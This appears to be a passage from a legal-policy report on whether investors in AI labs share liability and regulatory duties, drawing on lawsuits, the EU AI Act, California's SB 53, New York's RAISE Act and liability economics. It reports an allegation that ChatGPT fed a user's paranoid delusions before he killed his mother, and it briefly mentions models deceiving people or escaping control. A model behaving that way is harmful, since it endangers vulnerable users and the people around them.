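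Aiding and abetting also depends on a valid claim against the main wrongdoer, as Elon Musk's case against OpenAI shows. Musk accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust when it moved toward a for-profit structure, and accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers threw out two other claims against Microsoft in January 2026 but let the aiding and abetting claim go to trial. She was ruling on summary judgment, which is a more demanding test than the one Garcia's claims had passed.

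The jury found in May that Musk had sued OpenAI and its co-founders too late. It deliberated for less than two hours and, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, did not decide whether Microsoft had aided and abetted. The verdict was advisory, but Fortune (2026) reports that the court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Local News Matters explains that this claim could not survive without the one against OpenAI. Microsoft won because Musk sued too late, so the outcome does not establish what Microsoft knew or how much it helped.

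### The Adams estate's case against Microsoft

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg of Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. That December, her estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft, and 20 OpenAI employees and investors not yet named, in a California state court. The estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's delusions over months of conversations and told him that his mother was watching him. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, report that it was the first wrongful death case over a chatbot to target Microsoft.

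The case against Microsoft centers on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The estate alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week so it could launch one day before Google, and that Microsoft approved the release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". First County Bank, which brought the case for the estate, also accuses Altman of overriding the safety team's objections, according to Courthouse News.

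If Microsoft did approve the release, it took part in a product decision as well as investing, and the estate could sue it for its own negligence without piercing the corporate veil. But "approved" could mean that Microsoft had a contractual veto and chose not to use it, or that it gave an opinion OpenAI was free to ignore. Records from the two companies' joint safety board could help show which it was, if the board reviewed GPT-4o.

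The estate also says that Microsoft "directly benefited from GPT-4o's commercialization" and helped bring the model to market. Carrier Management (2025), which reports this claim, also quotes GPT-4o's system card, where OpenAI described the model's risks and tests and thanked Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment".

The thanks to Microsoft's staff are useful evidence that they took part in safety work on the model, but not that they knew OpenAI had cut the testing short or that they could have stopped the launch. Microsoft might even cite the thanks to show that its staff were trying to make the model safer.

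The estate's emphasis on benefit and marketing may come from a rule in California's product liability law. Courts there can hold a company strictly liable for a product it neither made nor sold if the company profited directly from the sales, played a necessary part in bringing the product to market, and had substantial influence over how others made or distributed it. In 2020 a California appeals court drew on this reasoning when it held that Amazon could be liable for a laptop battery that another company had sold through Amazon's website.

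Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI and its cloud services would help the estate prove the first two conditions, but Microsoft's influence over GPT-4o itself would be harder to prove.

Microsoft did not immediately comment on the lawsuit. It could argue, as Google did in Garcia's case, that it neither made nor distributed the chatbot. It could also deny that it had any power over the launch. Pointing out that Adams never used ChatGPT would help it less, because California has let injured bystanders bring product claims since 1969.

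No ruling reported so far has addressed whether Microsoft is liable. On December 29, 2025, Soelberg's estate filed a separate federal lawsuit over his suicide, and the defendants asked the judge to dismiss or pause it because of the Adams case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one. Courthouse News adds that he accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. He ruled only on which court should hear the claims.

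Rulings in California may soon affect many more families. The Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* explains that the state has brought GPT-4o cases from several counties before one court in San Francisco because they raise common questions. In July 2026, lawyers told a judge there that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

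### Whom the states sued

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Neither *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) nor *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) mentions a claim against Microsoft or any other backer. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman separately that month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

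The states' main claim helps explain why they focused on OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states chiefly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. A deception claim is easiest to bring against the company that made the misleading statements. To add Microsoft, the states would probably need evidence that it made similar statements or helped OpenAI make them. They also had less need for a second defendant that could pay, because OpenAI is far richer than Character.AI.

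Families have sometimes also chosen to leave out a possible defendant. In June 2026 Kristie Carrier sued over her daughter's death. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) describes OpenAI's operations as "powered by Microsoft Corporation" in a paragraph about OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but Carrier does not appear to have sued Microsoft. Adding a backer as a defendant gives a family another possible source of compensation, but it also means facing more lawyers and proving more facts. Garcia's lawyers also narrowed their case. At a hearing in April 2025, they said they wanted to drop Alphabet, Google's parent company, while keeping Google.

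In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued Altman and five OpenAI companies, including the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The state argues that its courts have jurisdiction over the Foundation because the Foundation sets the safety mission and business objectives of the companies below it and publishes the rules that OpenAI's models are meant to follow.

Under the reasoning in *Bestfoods*, setting objectives for a subsidiary is normal for a parent company, but writing the rules for how a model should behave is much closer to working on the product. The same argument could apply to an outside backer that wrote or approved such rules, though not to one that only paid for them.

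### Selling under one's own name

A backer that puts its own name on the product is easier to sue. Under a rule many US states follow, a company that sells another's product as its own is liable as if it had made it, and the actual manufacturer remains liable too. The plaintiff must show that the company was in the business of selling or distributing such products, that it presented this one as its own, and that a defect caused the injury.

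If a court accepted that a chatbot is a product, this rule could have covered Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's model, and it could cover Apple's new Siri. In both cases, the company the public knows can also afford to pay damages. In Mina's case, the rule makes the small app company liable for Heron's faults as well as its own, but the family still needs another legal ground to hold the backer liable.

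A company that licenses its logo but has no substantial part in designing, making or distributing the product can usually avoid liability under this rule. A backer whose name does not appear on the product usually can too. The rule therefore does not affect the large investors in Anthropic or OpenAI unless they also sell the models as their own.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive has a similar rule, which applies to products put on the market from December 9, 2026. Each member state must write the directive into national law. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles one issue that troubled Judge Conway. Under the directive, a manufacturer is a company that makes a product, has someone else make it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name or trademark on it.

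Suppose the app company launches Mina in France in January 2027, and a fault in Heron leads Mina to give a child dangerous advice about a medicine, causing the child €400,000 of losses. The app company is liable as the manufacturer of Mina, and the lab is liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. The family can claim the full €400,000 from either company, and the companies can then argue about how to divide it. A contract between the companies can't reduce what they owe the child. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU.

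The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against a company that holds most of the technical information. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant shows that the claim is plausible. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that there was a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

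Under the directive, a backer's liability depends on what it did with the product, not on how many shares it owns. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer. This could cover a backer that uses its license to retrain its own copy of Heron and then sells it. Digital services that a product needs to work can count as components, so a cloud company might be liable if its service was defective and caused the harm. That is unlikely to help a family whose child received bad advice from a model if the servers worked properly. A backer that only provides money is not liable under the directive, so an injured person would need another ground in national law for a claim against it.

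Companies may also dispute whether bad advice is a defect in the software. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product under the old directive. The new directive covers software, but its preamble still excludes information such as the content of media files and e-books. A chatbot's answer resembles both software and information, and courts will have to decide how to treat it.

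## Which companies AI laws reach

Unlike a court hearing an injury claim, lawmakers writing AI laws have to decide in advance which companies will have duties. They can pick a company because it trained a model, because it sells a product under its own name, because it uses an AI system in its work, or because its corporate group is large. The main laws on frontier models in the EU, California and New York combine these tests in different ways. None of them gives a company safety duties merely for investing in a lab.

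To see the differences, suppose the lab trained Heron with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations (a 3 followed by 26 zeros) and had revenue of $40 million last year. Its backer has revenue of $300 billion and owns 30% of the lab's shares, all non-voting. The app company has revenue of $8 million, gave Heron a little extra training on school subjects, and sells it as Mina in California, New York and France.

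### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of tasks, on its provider, normally the company that develops it and markets it in the EU under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that trains a model and sells it is the provider, even if it uploads the model to a site that another company hosts. Heron's provider is therefore its lab, not the cloud company. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

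A company that commissions a model from someone else and puts it on the market also counts as its provider. This could matter for Apple, whose new Siri runs on a custom Gemini model. The guidelines suggest that Apple is the provider if Google built the model on Apple's behalf and only Apple puts it on the EU market, but that Google is the provider if it is supplying Apple with a version of its own model. The companies have not published enough of their contract to show which arrangement applies.

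Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Most must also document the model and give information to companies that build on it, which should help the app company understand what it is selling. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Heron's training used 30 times that many operations, so its lab has all these duties despite its small revenue, while the backer has none of them.

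These duties began in August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, sets out the Commission's procedures.

The app company has separate duties as the provider of Mina, which the Act treats as an AI system built on a model. For example, it must make sure children know they are talking to an AI. The EU postponed several other rules in 2026, but it did not postpone this one, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

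In one situation, a lab can pass its duties as a model provider to a customer. Suppose the lab supplies Heron to the app company in the United States and clearly forbids its use in the EU. If the app company sells Mina in France anyway, the guidelines treat the app company as the provider of Heron itself. The app company would then have to document and test a model it did not train. It would be at fault for ignoring the ban, but French families would depend on a company that knows little about how Heron works.

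### Retraining another company's model

A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider if, under the European Commission's test, the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission uses a threshold of more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says modifications will make companies providers only in exceptional circumstances.

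For Heron, a third is 10²⁶ operations. If the app company used 10²² operations to train Heron on school subjects, it would need 10,000 times as many to reach that threshold. Under the rule, thousands of small businesses don't have to prepare safety files for models they have barely changed.

The rule is less convincing for a backer with a license to the weights. Suppose the backer retrains its own copy of Heron with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. It would not clearly count as a provider, because that is half the threshold for modifying Heron, yet it is five times the amount at which the EU would presume that a new model poses systemic risk. The amount of computing is also a poor measure of danger here, because a small amount of further training can undo a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests. The Commission could still depart from the threshold, which is a rough guide, if the backer's version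 was significantly riskier, and it has said that it may revise its approach.

The threshold also depends on what the modifier knows. If it cannot learn or estimate how much computing went into a model with systemic risk, the guidelines replace the usual threshold with a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For Heron, this is 30 times lower than the usual threshold. A lab that keeps its training figures secret could therefore cause a customer that modifies its model to count as a provider. A backer with engineers inside the lab would probably know the figures, so the higher threshold would apply.

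### How Article 25 moves duties along the supply chain

Article 25 of the AI Act deals with high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring, education and medical devices. A distributor, deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a system already on the market
- substantially modifies a system that remains high-risk
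- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

Mina is probably not high-risk when a child uses it for homework at home. But if a school starts using Mina to grade pupils, the school gives it a high-risk purpose and becomes its provider. The app company must then cooperate and give the school the information it needs, unless the company had clearly ruled out such uses. One sentence in Mina's terms could therefore leave the school with a provider's duties but no right to the app company's documents. That is reasonable if the company never tested Mina for grading and said so, but the school may be poorly equipped to do the testing.

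Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs. This could help a small company get test results from a lab. A backer that supplies only money does not count as a supplier.

Article 25 has little practical effect for now. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028.

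The Omnibus also made supervision depend partly on corporate ties. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider, or linked providers, made both. Grok on X would be a natural candidate, since both belong to SpaceX. National authorities would supervise Mina, because its maker is independent of Heron's lab. A minority stake probably would not link a backer to a lab for this purpose. Even if it did, the supervisor would change, but the investor would not take on a provider's duties.

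The same regulation introduced the EU's ban on AI tools that undress people, which ties responsibility more closely to control of the system. A provider breaks the ban if its system can foreseeably make sexual images of people without their consent and it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The regulation's preamble suggests that a provider who keeps effective control, for instance by running the system on its own website, could also be expected to track and respond to misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images. The ban does not cover a company that finances the system but neither provides it nor uses it to make such images.

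### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

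All frontier developers must publish a short report on each new frontier model, with details such as its release date and intended uses. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against certain employees who raise concerns.

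A large frontier developer must also publish a framework explaining how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. The law leaves the content largely to the company. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

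SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can seek them, and only from large frontier developers. Heron's lab must still report incidents, but it faces no fine under the law if it doesn't. The state might try to use its general law on unfair business practices instead.

SB 53's affiliate rule determines whether a lab counts as large. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, but the law does not define control. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, interprets affiliates as "potentially including major investors".

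Other California laws suggest what "potentially" might mean. The state's corporations code defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. Under its consumer privacy law, control means holding more than half the votes, controlling the election of most directors, or having the power to exercise "a controlling influence" over management. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic would not meet any of these tests by themselves, and a right to be consulted probably wouldn't either. A contract that let a backer veto the lab's budget and every model launch would be much more likely to count as control, especially under the privacy law's wording.

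If Heron's backer did control the lab, the two companies' combined revenue would be about $300 billion, which would make the lab a large frontier developer with more duties. The backer would take on none of those duties, because the affiliate rule only adds up revenue. The lab would still have to write the framework and pay any fine.

A backer could become a frontier developer by training a model itself. SB 53 counts both the original training and later fine-tuning toward a model's computing total, so a slightly modified copy of Heron is arguably still a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing that "the person has used" or intends to use. The most natural reading is that a company needs more than 10²⁶ operations of its own, so neither the app company's 10²² nor the 5 × 10²⁵ that the backer used to retrain its copy would be enough.

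### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no lab had duties under it in early December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definitions of frontier developer, large frontier developer and affiliate as California's law, and also leaves control undefined. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts universities doing academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

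New York's act sets stricter deadlines and fines. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened. A large frontier developer faces up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Injured people cannot sue under the act, and it preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. A lab could argue that its backer or an app company was responsible.

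New York also requires large frontier developers to tell the state who owns them. A lab that is privately held, or has a privately held ultimate parent, must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or has held one in the past five years. A publicly traded lab only has to list owners of 50% or more. Microsoft would appear in OpenAI's filing as long as OpenAI stays private and Microsoft's stake is at least 5%. Anthropic, now a public company, would not have to list Amazon or Google, though its prospectus disclosed their stakes.

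New York's filing requirement is the only rule in the three laws that would reveal a minority backer to a regulator, and it covers only ownership. The filing does not have to include vetoes, licenses or conditions on funding, although a backer's influence may come mostly from those.

### Federal attempts to override state law

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so agencies have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

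A statute could directly specify which companies are responsible for a model's behavior. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September.

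SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and both state laws let officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own. The state laws impose duties on labs but not on their backers, so if Congress overrode these laws without imposing similar duties, neither group would have them.

### The three companies compared

In the starting example, where a small lab has a backer that does not control it, the three laws lead to these results. The New York entries apply from January 2027.

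| Company and law | Must publish a safety framework | Must report incidents | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, EU | No, but must assess and reduce serious risks | Yes | Up to €15 million, since 3% of its turnover is less |
| Lab, California | No, only a short report on each model | Yes, within 15 days | None in the law itself |
| Lab, New York | No, only a short report on each model | Yes, within 72 hours | None for these duties |
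| Backer, all three | No | No | None |
| App company, EU | No | No, unless Mina becomes high-risk | Up to 3% of turnover if it hides that Mina is an AI |
| App company, California and New York | No | No | None |

Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promised to write a framework and share it with the AI Office, but the EU does not require labs to publish one.

These laws also define "incident" differently. Suppose again that Mina tells a child to mix two cleaning products and the child ends up in the hospital. In the EU, serious harm to one person's health can be a serious incident, so the lab may have to report it if it learns that Heron was the cause. In California and New York, a critical safety incident generally involves someone stealing or altering the model's weights, a loss of control, deception by the model that raises catastrophic risk, or a catastrophe. A catastrophe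 means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event. The child's poisoning fits none of these categories, and most of the harms in the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI probably don't either.

Changing one fact at a time reveals where duties appear or vanish.

| Change to the starting facts | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Backer gets most of the lab's votes | Lab becomes large, must publish a framework and can be fined | No change |
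| Backer has no votes but can veto budgets and launches | Depends on how a court defines control | No change |
| Backer gets most of the votes but has revenue of only $400 million | Lab is not large, because the total is $440 million | No change |
| Lab's own revenue rises to $600 million | Lab becomes large the following year, whoever owns it | No change |
| Lab used only 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train Heron | Neither law applies to Heron | No change |
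| Backer retrains its copy with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and sells it | Backer probably becomes a large frontier developer | Backer becomes the provider of its version |

Only the last change gives the backer duties, because in that case the backer has acted as a lab. The size of its stake affects what the two states require of the lab only if the stake gives the backer control. A 90% stake without votes would leave the lab in the lighter category unless the backer controlled it in some other way.

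The affiliate rule works better for companies that share a controlling owner. New York's definition of a person includes individuals, so if one billionaire controls both a small lab and a large car company, the car company's revenue counts toward the lab's total.

### Lobbying over the definitions

Before New York adopted the revenue test, the RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). If Heron's lab had spent $150 million of its backer's money on training, it would probably have been a large developer under that original version. It is not one under the final version, because money from an investor is not revenue.

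Hochul justified the changes by saying the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced the amendments a day before the 2026 session opened, replacing much of the bill's text with California's.

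The industry got a weaker law, but that doesn't show that anyone lobbied for the revenue test to protect small labs with rich backers. Matching California's definitions saves companies the cost of following two sets of rules, and it lets regulators check revenue, which is often easier to verify than computing costs. The revenue test can also cover a lab that the cost test would miss, such as a huge company's subsidiary that trained one frontier model cheaply.

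A California Legislature bill analysis reports that recent amendments to SB 53 also raised the revenue threshold for counting as a large developer and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. According to the law's opening section, such limits are meant to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That reason does not fit Heron's lab very well, since a company that has trained a model on this scale is at or near the frontier and has had a lot of money to spend.

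Legislators writing state chatbot laws must also decide whether to regulate the company that makes a model or the one that offers it to users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills in 2026, with varying requirements. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, puts its duties on the "operator" that makes the chatbot available and lets injured users sue. If Mina counted as a companion chatbot, the operator would be the app company, not Heron's lab or its backer.

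NPR reported in September 2026 that Google had helped draft chatbot laws. Google has an interest in how these laws define an operator, because it runs its own chatbot, Gemini, and also supplies models and cloud services to other companies. A narrow definition would protect it as a supplier but not as the owner of Gemini. Companies often help draft bills, and legislators may need their technical knowledge, so Google's involvement does not prove that it narrowed any definition. Comparing the wording Google proposed with the wording a state enacted would provide better evidence.

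### Whether the gap matters when the law covers the lab

For the best-known partnerships, leaving out the backer makes little difference to whether the public gets a safety framework. Anthropic's own revenue is far above the $500 million threshold, so it exceeds the threshold whether or not Amazon or Google counts as its affiliate. Google also trains its own frontier models and has duties for them regardless of its stake in Anthropic.

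There are good reasons to place one clear legal duty on the lab alone. The lab knows how it trained the model and can change it, so it is the company best able to carry out that duty. If every large shareholder also had to assess Heron, each might assume that another had done the work. Investors might also avoid asking about safety if asking made them responsible for it.

This case is weaker when the backer has something the lab lacks, such as information. A backer that runs Heron on its own servers might discover that someone has stolen the weights. SB 53 requires the lab to report certain thefts within 15 days of discovering them, but the backer does not have to tell the state, and only its contract might oblige it to tell the lab. The backer also has no clear duty to test its own copy of the model if it weakens the copy's safety training using less computing power than the thresholds require.

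Pressure from a backer is harder to assess. A published framework gives the lab a legal reason to refuse a rushed launch, since it can be fined for breaking its own rules. But California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far smaller than the payments a backer can withhold. Google's remaining conditional offer to Anthropic is $10 billion, or 10,000 times as much. The EU's fines come closer to that scale, since 3% of turnover is $900 million for a lab with a turnover of $30 billion. A backer that pushed for an early launch would not pay any of these fines itself, and they would affect it only through the value of its investment.

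The gap is most serious for a lab like Heron's, which has little revenue but a lot of money from an investor. In California, it can train a model as powerful as its larger rivals' without publishing a safety framework, because its investor does not control it. The EU's rules handle this case better because they apply based on the model, regardless of the lab's revenue.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any needed changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after. One stated aim is for "large frontier developer" to cover "well-resourced" developers, and Heron's lab is plainly one. The department must also consider whether outsiders can check that a company meets a definition. This favors a test based on published revenue over one based on control, because the contracts that could give a backer control are often secret.

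## How limited liability and tests of control affect spending on safety

The main AI laws put no safety duties on a backer as an investor, so its legal reason to spend money on safety is mostly the damages it might have to pay. The same is true of a lab deciding whether to take precautions beyond what those laws require. The threat of damages is a weaker incentive for a company that could never pay them, and it can discourage spending on safety if getting involved makes a company easier to sue.

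### Shavell's model of a firm that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modeled the choices of someone who might cause an accident, such as a firm running a dangerous plant. In the simplest version, the firm cares only about its average costs. It chooses an amount of care, x, measured in dollars. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident would cause harm L, and the firm has assets W. It can't pay more than it has, so it picks the x that minimizes

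x + p(x) · min(L, W)

where min(L, W) is whichever of the two is smaller.

The socially best amount of care minimizes x + p(x) · L, the cost of care plus the expected harm, because the victims bear whatever the firm does not pay. A firm that can cover the whole harm chooses this amount. A poorer firm stops spending on care when another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected payments, even if that dollar would save the victims much more. A firm with few enough assets takes no care.

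Suppose a lab can spend $20 million on extra testing, which would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. (These numbers are invented.) The lab is strictly liable, so it would owe damages for the harm even if it was careful.

| | Lab that can pay $10 billion | Lab with $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages without the testing | $100 million | $1 million |
| Expected damages with the testing | $50 million | $0.5 million |
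| Saving | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| Worth spending $20 million? | Yes | No |

The testing pays for itself only if the lab has more than $4 billion to lose. The managers of the poorer lab may simply be comparing the cost of a test with what their company stands to lose, without being callous or having planned to escape their debts.

Limited funds also affect which projects a firm takes on. Suppose the product would earn $60 million. Even with testing, it would cost society $70 million ($20 million for the tests and $50 million in expected harm), so it would be better not to launch it. The lab with $100 million would launch it untested, because it expects to pay only about $1 million in damages.

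The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. In this example, the testing would free the lab from liability, so it would be worth spending $20 million on for any lab with more than $2 billion, half the earlier threshold. This holds only if a court can tell afterwards which tests the lab should have run.

Victims cannot claim money already spent on care, so care is slightly cheaper for a firm that expects to lose everything in an accident. If the poorer lab paid for the tests out of its $100 million, its expected damages would fall by $0.6 million instead of $0.5 million, which is still far too little to change its decision.

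### How a control test can discourage oversight

One remedy Shavell discusses is extending liability to other parties, through vicarious liability or veil piercing. This reduces risk to the extent that those parties have assets at stake and can control what the firm does. Courts often decide whether to hold such a party liable by looking at how much control it exercised, so a rich backer with influence over a poor lab may avoid liability by not using that influence, even though it seems an ideal candidate for this remedy.

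Suppose a backer could reduce the chance of the $10 billion harm, again from 1% to 0.5%, by supervising the lab's safety work. Supervising would also raise the chance that a court would hold the backer liable for an accident from 5% to 60%. A liable backer would pay the full $10 billion. These numbers are also invented. The table compares this case with two rules under which supervision doesn't affect whether the backer is liable.

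| Chance that a court holds the backer liable | Expected liability without supervision | Expected liability with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% if it stays away, 60% if it supervises | $5 million | $30 million |
| 5% either way | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| 60% either way | $60 million | $30 million |

Supervision cuts the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million under all three rules. Under the control test, though, it adds $25 million to the backer's expected liability, on top of the supervisors' salaries. A backer that is almost never liable doesn't face that increase, but it has little reason to pay for supervision. If supervision costs $20 million, it saves money only for the backer that has a 60% chance of being held liable whether or not it supervises.

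In this example, supervision halves the risk, so it raises the backer's expected liability only if it more than doubles the chance that a court holds the backer liable. An increase from 5% to 9% would still leave the backer better off, before counting the cost of supervising. An estimate of 60% is probably too high for a backer that supervises carefully, since a negligence claim requires carelessness. Still, a backer's lawyers might advise it not to supervise, because a jury will see the safety work only after it has failed. In the Adams estate's case, for example, Microsoft's help with GPT-4o's safety could be used as evidence that the company took part in releasing the model.

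Companies that sell franchises have faced this problem for decades. A restaurant chain that licenses its name and methods to an independent owner needs some control over the restaurant to protect its brand. *Vicarious Liability*, an article from the law firm Wiley, points out that federal rules include significant control or assistance in the definition of a franchise, but that control also makes the chain liable for the owner's wrongs. The chain can't give up all control and still run a franchise. *Franchisors in a Jam* (Emerson, 2022) says that franchisors "tread lightly" when they set up oversight, so that it doesn't become control of daily operations.

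Courts can reduce the problem by asking whether a company controlled the particular thing that went wrong. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2004) ruled that a franchisor is vicariously liable only if it controlled, or had the right to control, the daily operation of the specific part of the business that allegedly caused the harm. Arby's set many standards for a restaurant's quality and operations, but it had no right to control how the restaurant's owner supervised employees, so it was not liable for that supervision.

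A similar rule for AI would let a backer audit a lab's finances or set security standards without becoming liable for what the model says to children. But it would discourage the backer from supervising tests that might protect those children, because supervising them would make it liable. Since the rule counts a right to control as well as its use, a backer with a contractual veto over launches could not escape liability just by never using the veto, although it might decline to ask for one in the next contract.

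### Hansmann and Kraakman's case against limited liability for torts

A rule that ignored control would avoid this problem. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that shareholders should pay, in proportion to their shares, whatever a company's victims cannot collect from the company. Shareholders would keep limited liability for the company's ordinary debts.

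They treat the two differently because a bank can check a company's assets before lending to it, and charge more interest or demand a guarantee if those assets look too small. A pedestrian hit by the company's truck has no such chance. Limited liability therefore lets owners decide by themselves how much of their property injured strangers can claim. Some victims are also customers, and for them the test would be whether they could have judged the risk beforehand. A parent who pays for the homework tutor Mina has a contract with the app company but could hardly have known about a fault in Heron, the model behind it, so the parent would probably count as an involuntary creditor.

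Hansmann and Kraakman chose to make shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings, rather than making each liable for everything. If a hotel fire caused $200 million more damage than the hotel company could pay, an investor with 5% of the shares would owe $10 million under their rule, instead of possibly owing the full $200 million. If a lab with $100 million caused $10 billion of harm, a backer with 30% of the shares would owe about $3 billion. The backer would owe this whether or not it had supervised the lab closely, so it would gain from any supervision that made an accident less likely. If $20 million of testing halved a 1% risk of such an accident, it would save the backer about $15 million in expected payments and all the shareholders together about $50 million, so they would have good reason to want the lab to do the testing.

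Shareholders might escape liability by selling their shares as soon as they heard of a disaster. To prevent this, liability would fall on whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims, when managers learned that claims were very likely, or when the company dissolved without a successor, whichever came first. Rich investors might also disguise their shares as loans, but Hansmann and Kraakman thought courts could treat the worst examples as shares. Convertible notes, which backers have held in both Anthropic and Character.AI, would make this harder, because a note can be an ordinary loan for years before it converts into shares.

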